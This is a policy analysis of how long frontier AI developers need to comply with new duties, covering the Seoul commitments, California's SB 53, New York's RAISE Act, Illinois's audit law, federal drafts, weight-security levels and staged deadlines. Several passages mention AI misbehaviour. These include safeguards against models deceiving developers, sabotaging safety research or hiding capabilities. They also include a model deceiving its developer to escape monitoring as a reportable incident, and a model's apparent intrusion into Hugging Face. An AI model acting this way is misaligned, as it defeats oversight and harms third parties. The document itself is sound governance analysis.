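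The AI Office took three weeks to send its first requests, whereas the Irish data protection authority took two years to circulate a draft decision about Twitter. This comparison exaggerates the AI Office's relative speed, because a request comes at the start of a case and a draft decision comes near the end. The AI Office may also be short of staff, as the data protection authorities were. The Commission calculated in 2025 that the new supervisory work in its proposal would need 53 full-time staff, only 15 of whom it could move from other jobs.

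## How frontier developers met their first deadlines

Frontier developers faced two deadlines before the EU could fine them. The first, in February 2025, was voluntary. The second came on 1 January 2026, when a California law took effect. Outsiders can check fairly easily whether a company published its frontier AI framework on time, but it is much harder to tell whether the company follows it.

### The Seoul commitments

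Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to assess the risks of their models, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would do this. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), so the first signatories had just under nine months.

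The number of signatories later rose to 20. The UK government last updated *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, adding organisations to the list, so some signatories may have had much less time than the original 16.

The publication dates below come from Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, who collected every public version of the companies' frameworks.

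| First framework published | Companies |
|---|---|
| September 2023 to 17 May 2024, before the summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| June and July 2024 | Naver, Magic |
| 3 to 11 February 2025 | Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, xAI (draft only) |
| 17 February 2025 | NVIDIA |
| None found | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |

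Half of the 20 companies published a finished framework by the end of the Paris summit. xAI had only a draft, NVIDIA was six days late, and the other eight published nothing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counted eight companies without a framework in November 2025, including all three Chinese signatories, and Zhu still found only 12 companies with frameworks in September 2026. There was no penalty for breaking the promise. Some of the eight, such as IBM and Samsung, may have thought it barely applied to them because they were not training the most capable models. That excuse is weaker for Mistral and Zhipu, whose main business is large models.

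Three of the ten punctual companies had published before they signed, so the deadline required no new document from them. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) found only four frameworks in September 2024, four months after the summit, though it did not count Naver's, which may not have met its definition. Five more companies and xAI then published within nine days of each other the following February. Websites had similarly rushed out new privacy policies in May 2018. In both cases, the publication dates do not show when the work began.

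xAI took longest to finish. By mid-May 2025 it had missed a deadline it had set itself for the final version, as Wiggers (2025), in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, reported. It published that version on 20 August, six months after the Paris summit.

The Midas Project (2025), an AI industry watchdog, judged the frameworks more strictly and found in February 2025 that ten of the 16 original signatories had not fulfilled every part of the promise. Six of the ten received an F, and these were probably the six that had published nothing. The other four, including Meta and xAI, had published incomplete documents. No company scored above a B-minus. The group campaigns for stricter oversight, so its grades are less useful than its count, which agrees with the publication dates.

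### Ninety-four days to comply with SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first US law to make such frameworks compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it applied from 1 January 2026, 94 days later. The lead time was 25 months for the GDPR and 14 months for the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models.

Developers had more warning than that. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a working group, which reported in June 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) said SB 53 was written to carry out that group's recommendations and called the bill "a very light-touch approach".

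The law defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, which also have annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and comply with a framework for their frontier models and review it at least once a year, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

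Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models, normally every quarter. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. These developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, and incidents that threaten imminent death or serious injury to a public safety authority within 24 hours. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to have these duties.

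The think tank Brookings estimates that the law covers five to eight large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also says that no current model meets the computing threshold. The two claims cannot both be true, because a company with no such model would not be a frontier developer. The first is more credible, since several developers have published documents specifically to comply with the law.

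All five of those companies, and xAI, had some framework online when the law took effect:

| Developer | Latest framework on 1 January 2026 | Next version or new document |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 December 2025 | March 2026 |
| xAI | 30 December 2025 | June 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | April 2026 |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | May 2026 |
| Meta | February 2025 | April 2026 |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | February 2026 |

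Only Anthropic and xAI had written for the new law, SB 53. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced a separate document for it, alongside the safety policy the company had published since 2023. xAI (2025) stated that its framework complied with the Act. The others apparently relied on older frameworks, although Zhu's collection may not include every compliance page on their websites. On 28 May 2026, almost five months after the law took effect, OpenAI (2026) published a document that it named as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI was not necessarily late, because its older framework may have satisfied the law until then.

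These companies are a poor test of whether three months is long enough, because each had already written a framework and was adapting an existing document. Zhu found only nine material changes between xAI's August and December versions. At most, SB 53 shows that a rich company can adapt its own safety policy in about three months. It provides no evidence on how long a newcomer would need to write its first one, and regulators could learn more about that from the Seoul deadline.

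xAI's record suggests that penalties may help companies meet deadlines. It published its voluntary framework six months late and its compulsory one two days early. But by December it could work from the voluntary framework it had published in August, so the law may explain little of the improvement.

### How much the frameworks contained

Just before SB 53 took effect, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted all of its competitors' best practices would have scored 54%.

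All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors, who in other industries check that staff follow the rules. Many frameworks used phrases like "may consider" in their most important commitments, such as those on pausing development, so it is hard to show that a company has broken them.

The scores don't measure compliance with SB 53, because the criteria are far more demanding than the law. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. They scored what companies had written down, so a company with good practices and a thin document would do badly. The low scores show how little a company could promise and still have a framework to publish. SB 53 makes developers keep their promises but leaves them a good deal of freedom in choosing what those are.

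### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's framework. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards that the framework required at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do.

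OpenAI replied that its framework required them only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model.

The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not be sure the new model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led the world on tests of autonomous work. It added that OpenAI should have corrected any unclear text before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that also disputed the company's reading, found nothing ambiguous in the wording.

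The second answer is harder for OpenAI to counter. SB 53 lets a developer amend its framework as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason, so OpenAI could easily have settled the question with an amendment. The evidence on autonomy is less clear, because OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test and relied on substitutes and its own staff's judgement, which outsiders cannot check.

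The Attorney General's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny any investigation. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a regulator is working on a case or has dropped it, as with the GDPR. Later in the year, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI about the July intrusion into Hugging Face, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They were concerned that the model had operated without adequate safeguards.

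The dispute shows a drawback of turning voluntary documents into legal ones. OpenAI had last revised its framework in April 2025, before SB 53 passed, presumably without considering how a prosecutor would read it. With more time, the company might have clarified the wording, though 94 days was ample to fix one ambiguous sentence. By May 2026 it had split the material into two documents. The new *Frontier Governance Framework* is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements", while the older framework also covers practices that go beyond them. Anthropic had made a similar split the previous December. Companies that do this can argue in court that only the narrower document is binding.

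### Revisions after the law took effect

Zhu studied whether readers could learn what a company had changed in its framework from the company's own announcements. He compared successive versions commitment by commitment and counted a change as "silent" if the company's account did not identify it. Of the material changes, 30% were silent, or 64% if changes the company mentioned only vaguely are included. Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them.

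The rate did not fall after 1 January 2026, when the duty to justify changes began. Under the strict reading, it was 60% in the three revisions before that date and 67% in the five after. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect. Language models also did most of the coding, with Zhu resolving disputed cases. The result is still plausible, because SB 53 requires a company to explain why it changed its framework but not to list what it changed.

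Microsoft's revision is a small example of how a legal minimum can lower a standard. In its 2025 framework, the company promised a discussion of possible improvements every six months. In the February 2026 version, it promised one at least every 12 months, which is all the law requires. Microsoft described this in its list of changes as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

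xAI's June 2026 revision raises a more direct question of compliance. Zhu found 44 material changes and no published account of any of them. One replaced a numerical limit, a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK, with a general description of how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. SB 53 does not define "material modification", but a revision on this scale would very probably qualify. In that case xAI owed the public a justification by the end of July. It may have published one somewhere that Zhu did not look, and no regulator has said publicly that it broke the law.

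In July 2026 a panel convened by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development at dangerous thresholds (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)). SB 53 lets a company remove a commitment it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new text and gives its reason.

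### What California still has to settle

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the fullest account of how SB 53 is being put into practice. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence. Companies design their own risk management and disclose what supports it, and public bodies then verify their claims. Lawmakers can regulate further once they know more.

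The report, published ten months after the law took effect, still treats some basic matters as choices for California to make, including which companies such policies should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. Developers had therefore written their frameworks without knowing how much detail the state would expect. Larger American companies had faced similar uncertainty over Section 404. The uncertainty was less of a burden for frontier developers, because SB 53 lets them choose their own methods and no auditor had to approve the result.

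Singer and colleagues are more worried about verification. They want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure companies report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One of the writers now works at California's Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and one of the advisers has joined OpenAI. These ties give them unusual knowledge of the practical problems, but are also a reason to look elsewhere for the harshest criticism.

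Incident reports and internal risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025). The state's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised annual summaries from 1 January 2027. Until then, people outside government cannot tell whether developers report incidents on time, and the summaries may not show which developers were late.

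Smaller developers may be further behind. In July 2026, National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advised companies to check whether the law applied to them and start building the internal procedures it requires. This advice came six months late for any company that needed it, but law firms write such articles to attract clients, so it does not show that many companies had done nothing.

### New York, Illinois and the auditors

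Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it applies from 1 January 2027, which gives developers about a year. It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and, like SB 53, requires them to publish frameworks and report incidents. Its 72-hour deadline for incident reports is much shorter than SB 53's. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

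Developers must also register with the state by the same date. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, 52 days before the deadline. That is little time, but registering is simple for a handful of companies with large legal departments. The 72-hour limit for reporting incidents will probably be harder to meet, as many companies found with the GDPR's equivalent rule on data breaches, though frontier developers have had a year's practice with California's 15-day limit. A state spokesperson declined to say what action New York would take against companies that fail to register.

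Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The state legislature had passed it by mid-June 2026, so developers will have had little more than half a year to prepare. Its duties resemble California's, with the important addition that developers must hire an independent auditor to check whether they are complying with their own policies (Fortune (2026)).

An audit of this kind could check things no outsider can see now, such as whether OpenAI applied its framework correctly to a model like GPT-5.3-Codex. But the company can rewrite the framework it is audited against, and, as Zhu points out, an auditor who reads only the current version accepts every unannounced change as the new baseline. Qualified auditors may also be hard to find. Outside professionals were in short supply even for Section 404, when companies could turn to long-established accounting firms.

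California passed its own law on AI auditors in 2026 but has until 2029 to set up the registry the law calls for. Illinois developers will probably need auditors well before then. An Ohio bill of December 2025 proposed a voluntary licence for auditing firms, which specialists call independent verification organisations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that many of the American bills acknowledge the lack of standards for assessing AI systems or the assessors themselves. Legislators are filling the gap with existing guidance from governments, international bodies and academics.

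### Federal proposals

Congress could replace all of these dates. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license most of the organisations that assess frontier models for catastrophic risk. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would go further by requiring large developers to undergo an assessment every six months.

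*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, reports that the federal government's stated aim is a national framework that can override the state laws. It also found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law. That helps explain why developers met SB 53's deadline so easily, and it is a reason not to expect them to comply as quickly with a law that requires something new.

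On 2 June 2026, the day after the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, OpenAI proposed writing the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Such a law could keep much of the substance of the state laws while resetting their dates.

Earlier attempts to override state AI laws failed. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision limiting state regulation of AI from a bill, and that autumn House Republicans considered adding a moratorium to the annual defence bill but dropped the idea (DC Journal). The second attempt fell within SB 53's 94-day lead time. A developer that hoped Congress would override SB 53 therefore had some reason to wait, as small American companies had waited for the next extension of Section 404. Anthropic and xAI still published their frameworks that December. They had little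 to gain from waiting, since adapting an existing document cost far less than a first audit of financial controls.

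## Lead times and phase-in designs for frontier AI duties

Legislators setting new deadlines for frontier developers have little direct evidence. The first compulsory deadlines came only in 2025 and 2026, and California's applied mostly to companies that had already done much of the work. The record of compliance with the GDPR and Section 404 is far longer, but it concerns very different organisations. The GDPR applied to millions of organisations and Section 404 to several thousand listed companies, while SB 53 covers perhaps five to eight large developers.

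### How far the comparison holds

The fixed costs that led small companies to lobby over Section 404 are least relevant to frontier AI rules. California, New York and Illinois reserve their main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The $4.36 million that larger American companies spent on average in their first year of Section 404 would be less than 1% of that revenue. The Great American AI Act, the federal discussion draft of June 2026, would also apply lighter duties, such as incident reports, to frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but only the large ones would need an auditor.

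The problem of late standards applies fully to frontier AI. Developers got the EU's code of practice 23 days before their duties began. Illinois tells AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the field has hardly any. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a plan for an auditing profession, notes that existing rules contain few substantive safety standards. Most only require a company to have some kind of policy.

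Frontier AI auditors are scarce because few people can do the work, whereas in 2004 accounting firms had the skills but had to serve thousands of companies at once. The handful of frontier developers needs only a few audit teams, but Brundage and colleagues think it may be hard to find enough disinterested auditors quickly without recruiting from universities.

Even wealthy companies seem to leave this work to the last month, since Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published the frameworks they had promised in Seoul within days of the Paris summit.

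The GDPR's weak enforcement carries over only in part to frontier AI. Zhou expects the GDPR's inconsistent enforcement to recur wherever the AI Act relies on national authorities, but the AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models. It has so few companies to watch that it can look at every one, though a rich developer can afford to contest every decision, as Meta did in Ireland.

Frontier AI rules face a problem that the GDPR and Sarbanes-Oxley did not, because a rule drafted around one generation of AI models will first apply to a later one. A company's payroll controls, by contrast, were much the same in 2004 as in 2002.

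### Lead time by duty

The ranges below are inferences from the record, and no study has tested them. They run from the adoption of the final text and assume that the developer starts promptly and the regulator publishes its forms and definitions on time.

| Duty | Closest precedent | Bottleneck | Inferred lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | SB 53 and the Seoul commitments | Writing promises the company can keep | 3–6 months, or 6–9 for a first framework |
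| Incident reporting | The GDPR's 72-hour breach notice | Deciding what counts as an incident | 3–6 months |
| Model documentation | The GDPR's records of processing | An agreed template, and facts about old models | 3–6 months for new models, 12 for old ones |
| Security against criminals and insiders | GDPR work on old computer systems | Staff time and changes to how researchers work | About 12 months |
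| Security against hostile states | None close | Buildings, chips and staff vetting | 24–48 months |
| Independent audit | Section 404(b) | Audit standards and qualified auditors | 18–24 months |

SB 53's 94 days were enough for companies that already had a framework. The Seoul signatories had nine months and half of them published one, but nobody could penalise the rest, so their record probably understates what a company could do under a legal duty. Six months would give lawyers time to find ambiguous sentences like the one in OpenAI's framework. New York and Illinois have allowed more time. The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York settled its final text on 27 March 2026, which leaves developers nine months. Illinois's framework duty becomes binding only in January 2028, almost 18 months after the governor signed the law. The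 need to prepare can hardly justify that delay, since the same companies have had to publish frameworks in California since January 2026.

Incident reporting gave companies much more trouble under the GDPR, but frontier developers have had nearly a year's practice in California. Their harder problem is working out what counts as an incident. In the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which may differ in detail from the signed law, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, but a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the federal draft requires no actual harm but leaves out deception.

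The EU's definition fits worse still. Its drafters wrote it for AI systems and never adapted it for models, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Of the four kinds of harm it lists, only serious harm to property or the environment could plausibly cover the intrusion into Hugging Face. A developer that works in all these places will probably build one procedure around the broadest definition and the shortest reporting deadline. Each further law then adds little work, so three months should be enough time for a developer that already reports in California to comply.

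Documentation is easy if the developer writes it while building the model. Ponemon's respondents found keeping GDPR records far easier than making the inventory that showed them what to record. The people who chose a new model's training data can note what they used, but those who chose the data for a model released two years ago may have left. The Illinois text accepts a model card or system card, the document developers commonly publish with a new model, if it contains the required facts. The federal draft would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) pilot a common template, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Three months after such a template is published would be enough time to document new models.

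#### Security

Security duties take the longest to meet, and companies given a short deadline would mostly produce documents. Specialists grade the protection of model weights, the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities, on a five-level scale from a 2024 RAND report. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker puts cybercrime groups and insiders at about level 3. At level 5, the developer is a priority target of a state.

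Nobody has published a measured time for reaching security level 5. The most detailed evidence is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written for a non-profit task force that includes security staff from the leading developers. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues wrote that keeping level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029 "requires starting now", which implies roughly two to four years. The draft calls for a network with no outside connection, in windowless, radio-shielded rooms that two vetted people must enter together, and for chips that decrypt a model's weights only inside the processor. Chipmakers need years to add such features, so a developer has to approach them while they are still designing the chip. The task force wants developers to do this slow work in advance, so they can switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to.

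The task force's estimate deserves some caution because the group exists to persuade developers to start early. But construction and chip design are slow in any industry, and the estimate covers only measures that engineers know how to build. Under the draft, developers would also screen incoming data for hidden attacks, though it describes reliable screening as an unsolved research problem. It leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. Developers can't comply with a rule that depends on unsolved research, however long the lead time, so a law should leave such items out or require only the best available effort.

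RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* supports a shorter lead time for part of the problem. It finds that developers could use proven technology to build very secure centres for running finished models. These would have fixed software and few connections, so RAND recommends them for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects. Work could begin today, but the centres would open later because RAND also urges detailed design and prototyping. The shortest route may rely largely on existing rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends adding AI-specific requirements to established security standards, and the task force took this approach in its draft, which builds on NIST's catalogue of controls.

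#### Independent audits

Congress created the PCAOB in July 2002, and the SEC approved its first full standard for the control audits required by Section 404(b) nearly 23 months later. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body to oversee AI auditors. If Congress created one in January 2027 and it moved at the same pace, it would have its first full standard in about December 2028. But the PCAOB had a stopgap standard after only nine months, and AI auditors could start with one too.

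How soon audits can be available also depends on how much assurance they must provide. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mostly judge a particular system. At the second, a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential material and assess the company as a whole. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, and only the top one would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. Several contributors work for organisations that test AI models and would gain business from compulsory audits, yet they acknowledge these limits. A law could require the lowest level soon and the second later, leaving out the top two until they are feasible.

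Illinois is the first state to require these audits, but law firms disagree about when its law takes effect. Cooley (2026) gives January 2028 for the whole law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates the company disclosure and whistleblower duties from January 2027 and the framework and audit duties from January 2028, which matches the engrossed text. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) expects developers to use the extra year to fit the new duties into what they already do for California and New York. A company that crosses the revenue line later gets only 90 days, but the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so the company should know in advance that it will be covered.

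The federal draft would require a first audit within one year of enactment and another every six months after that, all by licensed auditors. Within that first year, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to write the licensing rules, approve the auditors and leave them time to complete the first audits. The draft authorises $100 million a year for the centre and lets it pay experts above the normal federal scale. Even so, one year looks too short, and licensing would probably cause the delay.

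The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that government assessment could get round the shortage. With only about five frontier developers, it could be faster and more independent than assessment by a private profession that has to start from nothing. The institute was discussing a federal proposal that would require the centre to test each model before release. A developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so the requirement would bind only to the extent that the centre had enough staff to test on time.

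### What a lead time costs in capability

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many AI tests into one index. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering, the best score has risen by 14 points a year. Models without such reasoning improved by 6 points a year. Multiplying each rate by the length of the lead time gives the rise a legislator should expect before the rule applies:

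| Lead time | Rise at 14 points a year | Rise at 6 points a year | A past gap of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 | 1.5 | GPT-5 (August 2025) to Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), 3.1 |
| 12 months | 14 | 6 | o3-pro (June 2025) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), 15.0 |
| 24 months | 28 | 12 | GPT-4o (May 2024) to GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026), 27.4 |

A three-month wait makes little difference on this measure, because the expected gain is close to Epoch AI's margin of error for a single model such as Claude Fable 5, which is about three points either way. But progress comes in jumps. During SB 53's 94-day lead time, the best score rose by 5 points, from GPT-5's 150.0 to GPT-5.2 Pro's 155.1, compared with the 3.6 points expected from the trend.

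The index measures ability rather than danger, and no score marks the point where a model becomes hazardous. If a legislature had adopted a frontier AI law at the start of February 2024 with 24 months' notice, the law would have taken effect in the week OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model in the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. At the start of those two years, the best model was GPT-4, which scored 30 points lower.

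Equal gains on the index may also mean increasing gains in practical ability. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI has to take the logarithm of that length to get a roughly straight line. If the index behaves the same way, each further 14 points would correspond to task length growing by a roughly constant factor. The projection assumes that the trend continues. The older pace of 6 points would more than halve the projected gain, and a faster pace would raise it.

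### The case for more time and the case for less

Companies and their associations usually ask for more time, as they did over Section 404 and the EU's high-risk rules. New York moved the start of enforcement to January 2027, which gives developers longer to prepare, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The best argument for waiting is that a rule that starts before anyone knows how to do the work can lock in a bad method. The first Section 404 auditing standard led auditors to test far too much for three years, and Brundage and colleagues worry that AI audits could become a "checkbox exercise". Singer and colleagues call this a dilemma, because acting too early can entrench policies that don't work and acting too late can leave the public exposed.

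The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* makes the related argument that heavy or premature rules could delay the AI tools that would make compliance cheap. The paper deliberately pairs a writer who generally favours regulation with one who prefers to hold off for now, and both accept this point.

The argument for shorter lead times is that organisations have often left compliance work to the last weeks or waited for an extension. Civil society groups in Europe have pressed for full enforcement against frontier developers now. At current rates, capability would rise by 28 points during a two-year wait.

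Security specialists say that the work takes years, which suggests a long lead time, but also that it must begin at once. RAND called in 2024 for investments "starting today", and Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme so that American developers could reach level 5 if it became strategically important. Their argument supports adopting a security rule soon with a distant application date. Postponing the law instead would leave builders and chipmakers without a final text to plan around.

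The disagreement over lead times narrows when each duty is considered separately. More time helps when compliance depends on something that has yet to be produced, such as an audit standard or a shielded building. The record contains no evidence that it helps much with a framework or an incident form.

### Seven ways to set the dates

| Design | Where legislators or officials have used or proposed it | What it fixes | How people can game it |
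|---|---|---|---|
| One date for everyone | GDPR | Simple, and hard to misread | Companies wait, and one late standard can hold up every duty |
| Steps by duty or size | Section 404, AI Act, Illinois | Easy duties need not wait for hard ones | Companies stay below the size line, or lobby for one step at a time |
| Start tied to standards, with a latest date | Commission's 2025 proposal for high-risk AI | Companies get the instructions first | Anyone who can slow the standard can delay the rule to its latest date |
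| Transition for existing models | AI Act | Developers need not rebuild old models | They release early, or update an old model instead of naming a new one |
| Lenient first year | AI Act, CNIL's cookie rules | Companies learn before they risk a fine | They treat it as a year of extra lead time |
| Reports first, audits later | Section 404 for smaller companies | The public gets some information early | Managers report optimistically while nobody checks |
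| Start tied to cheap automated compliance | Institute for Law & AI | Small firms avoid high costs | Officials or toolmakers delay the trigger |

Phasing in duties by company size gave American companies an incentive to stay under $75 million of publicly held shares. A $500 million revenue threshold would be harder to avoid this way, because few frontier developers would give up sales to stay below it. The Illinois text also adds up the revenue of affiliated companies and counts computing used for later fine-tuning, so a developer can't avoid the duties by splitting the company or the training run. A revenue threshold still misses a laboratory that builds very capable models and sells nothing. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence Inc. as a developer that may not prioritize external release. Such a company could avoid the main duties for years, so the threshold for security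 duties should depend on the model rather than on sales.

Some duties start when a standard is ready, or on a fixed latest date if it isn't. If that date is far off, opponents of the rule can gain by delaying the standard, and some of them may sit on the committee that writes it. An earlier date reduces that gain. The regulator can also name an interim standard, as the PCAOB did in 2003, so that companies have one to follow if the final standard isn't ready by the latest date.

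A transition rule for existing models has to settle when an updated model counts as new. Under the Illinois text, a developer's own framework sets out how it decides when a change to a model is large enough to require a new report. A developer could therefore put much of a new generation's ability into an update and decide that the change was minor. Under the federal draft, the Secretary of Commerce could write the test instead, which is better for a rule that exempts older models.

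Requiring reports before audits would suit frontier developers better than it suited small American companies, because the developers already write most of the reports. The Illinois text limits liability much as the SEC did with "furnished" reports, but with no end date. Its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. This protects honest mistakes, but outsiders will struggle to tell them from self-serving misstatements until the audits begin.

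#### Waiting for automated compliance

The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a rule should start only when AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply, a condition it calls an "automatability trigger". In its sample clause, a hypothetical ban on exporting models with certain risky abilities would start one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that a tool existed to identify the covered models. The tool would have to be wrong no more than 1% of the time in either direction, be available to every firm on fair terms for at most $10,000 per model, and explain its results to a human reviewer.

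The proposal offers a delay to people who fear premature rules, and offers people who want rules a promise that does not depend on a later vote. In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025) expects AI to push compliance costs close to zero, and the institute adds that a model too weak to automate compliance is probably less dangerous too. That holds for risks that rise with general ability, but it is less reassuring for a model that is unusually good at one dangerous thing, such as hacking.

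For frontier developers, the idea also addresses the wrong problem. These few rich companies are waiting for standards, auditors and buildings rather than for a lower cost of compliance, and a compliance tool would not get the buildings built. The institute concedes that human testing of models and fixed waiting periods may be hard to automate, and that an unwilling government could delay the finding that puts the rule into effect. The companies the rule would bind are also among the best placed to build the tool, and they have a reason not to. The trigger would make more sense for rules that cover thousands of small firms, with a fixed latest date in case the finding never comes.

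A milder version of the idea needs no trigger. Regulators could treat proper use of an approved tool as evidence of compliance that an inspector may rebut, or inspect companies less often if they use one properly. This could shorten the work of documenting and testing models without delaying any duty.

### A law adopted in January 2027

If Congress adopted a frontier AI law on 15 January 2027, it could apply every duty after 24 months, about the GDPR's lead time, or stage the duties using the ranges above. The staged law would require the regulator to publish audit criteria by 15 January 2028 and make the first audit due nine months after publication, but no later than a fixed date.

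| Duty | Uniform rule | Staged rule | Expected rise in the index by the staged date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | 15 January 2029 | 15 April 2027 | 3.5 |
| Framework, and documentation of new models | 15 January 2029 | 15 July 2027 | 7 |
| Documentation of older models still in use | 15 January 2029 | 15 January 2028 | 14 |
| Security against criminals and insiders | 15 January 2029 | 15 January 2028 | 14 |
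| First independent audit | 15 January 2029 | 15 October 2028 if the criteria are on time, 15 January 2029 at the latest | 24.5 to 28 |
| Security against hostile states, for the most capable models | 15 January 2029 | 15 January 2030 | 42 |

Under the staged rule, the regulator could order corrections from the start but could not impose fines until 15 January 2028. That would give developers a declared grace period of nine months for incident reports and six months for frameworks.

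The uniform rule would give nearly two years to a company that needs three months to set up incident reporting, and probably too little time to one that has to order new chips. Epoch AI lists 13 models that set a record among reasoning models from September 2024 to June 2026, or one every seven or eight weeks. At that rate, about 14 more would appear before the uniform rule required anything, and one or two before the staged rule required incident reports.

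The two schedules differ most when there are delays. Suppose the audit criteria arrive a year late, in January 2029, which would be about as slow as the first Section 404 standard. Under the uniform rule, every duty would take effect in the same month that companies received the instructions for the hardest one. Companies could fairly object, and Congress would be under pressure to postpone the whole law. Under the staged rule, most duties would already have applied for a year or more. Auditors would have to use interim criteria by the latest date, or Congress could postpone the audit alone.

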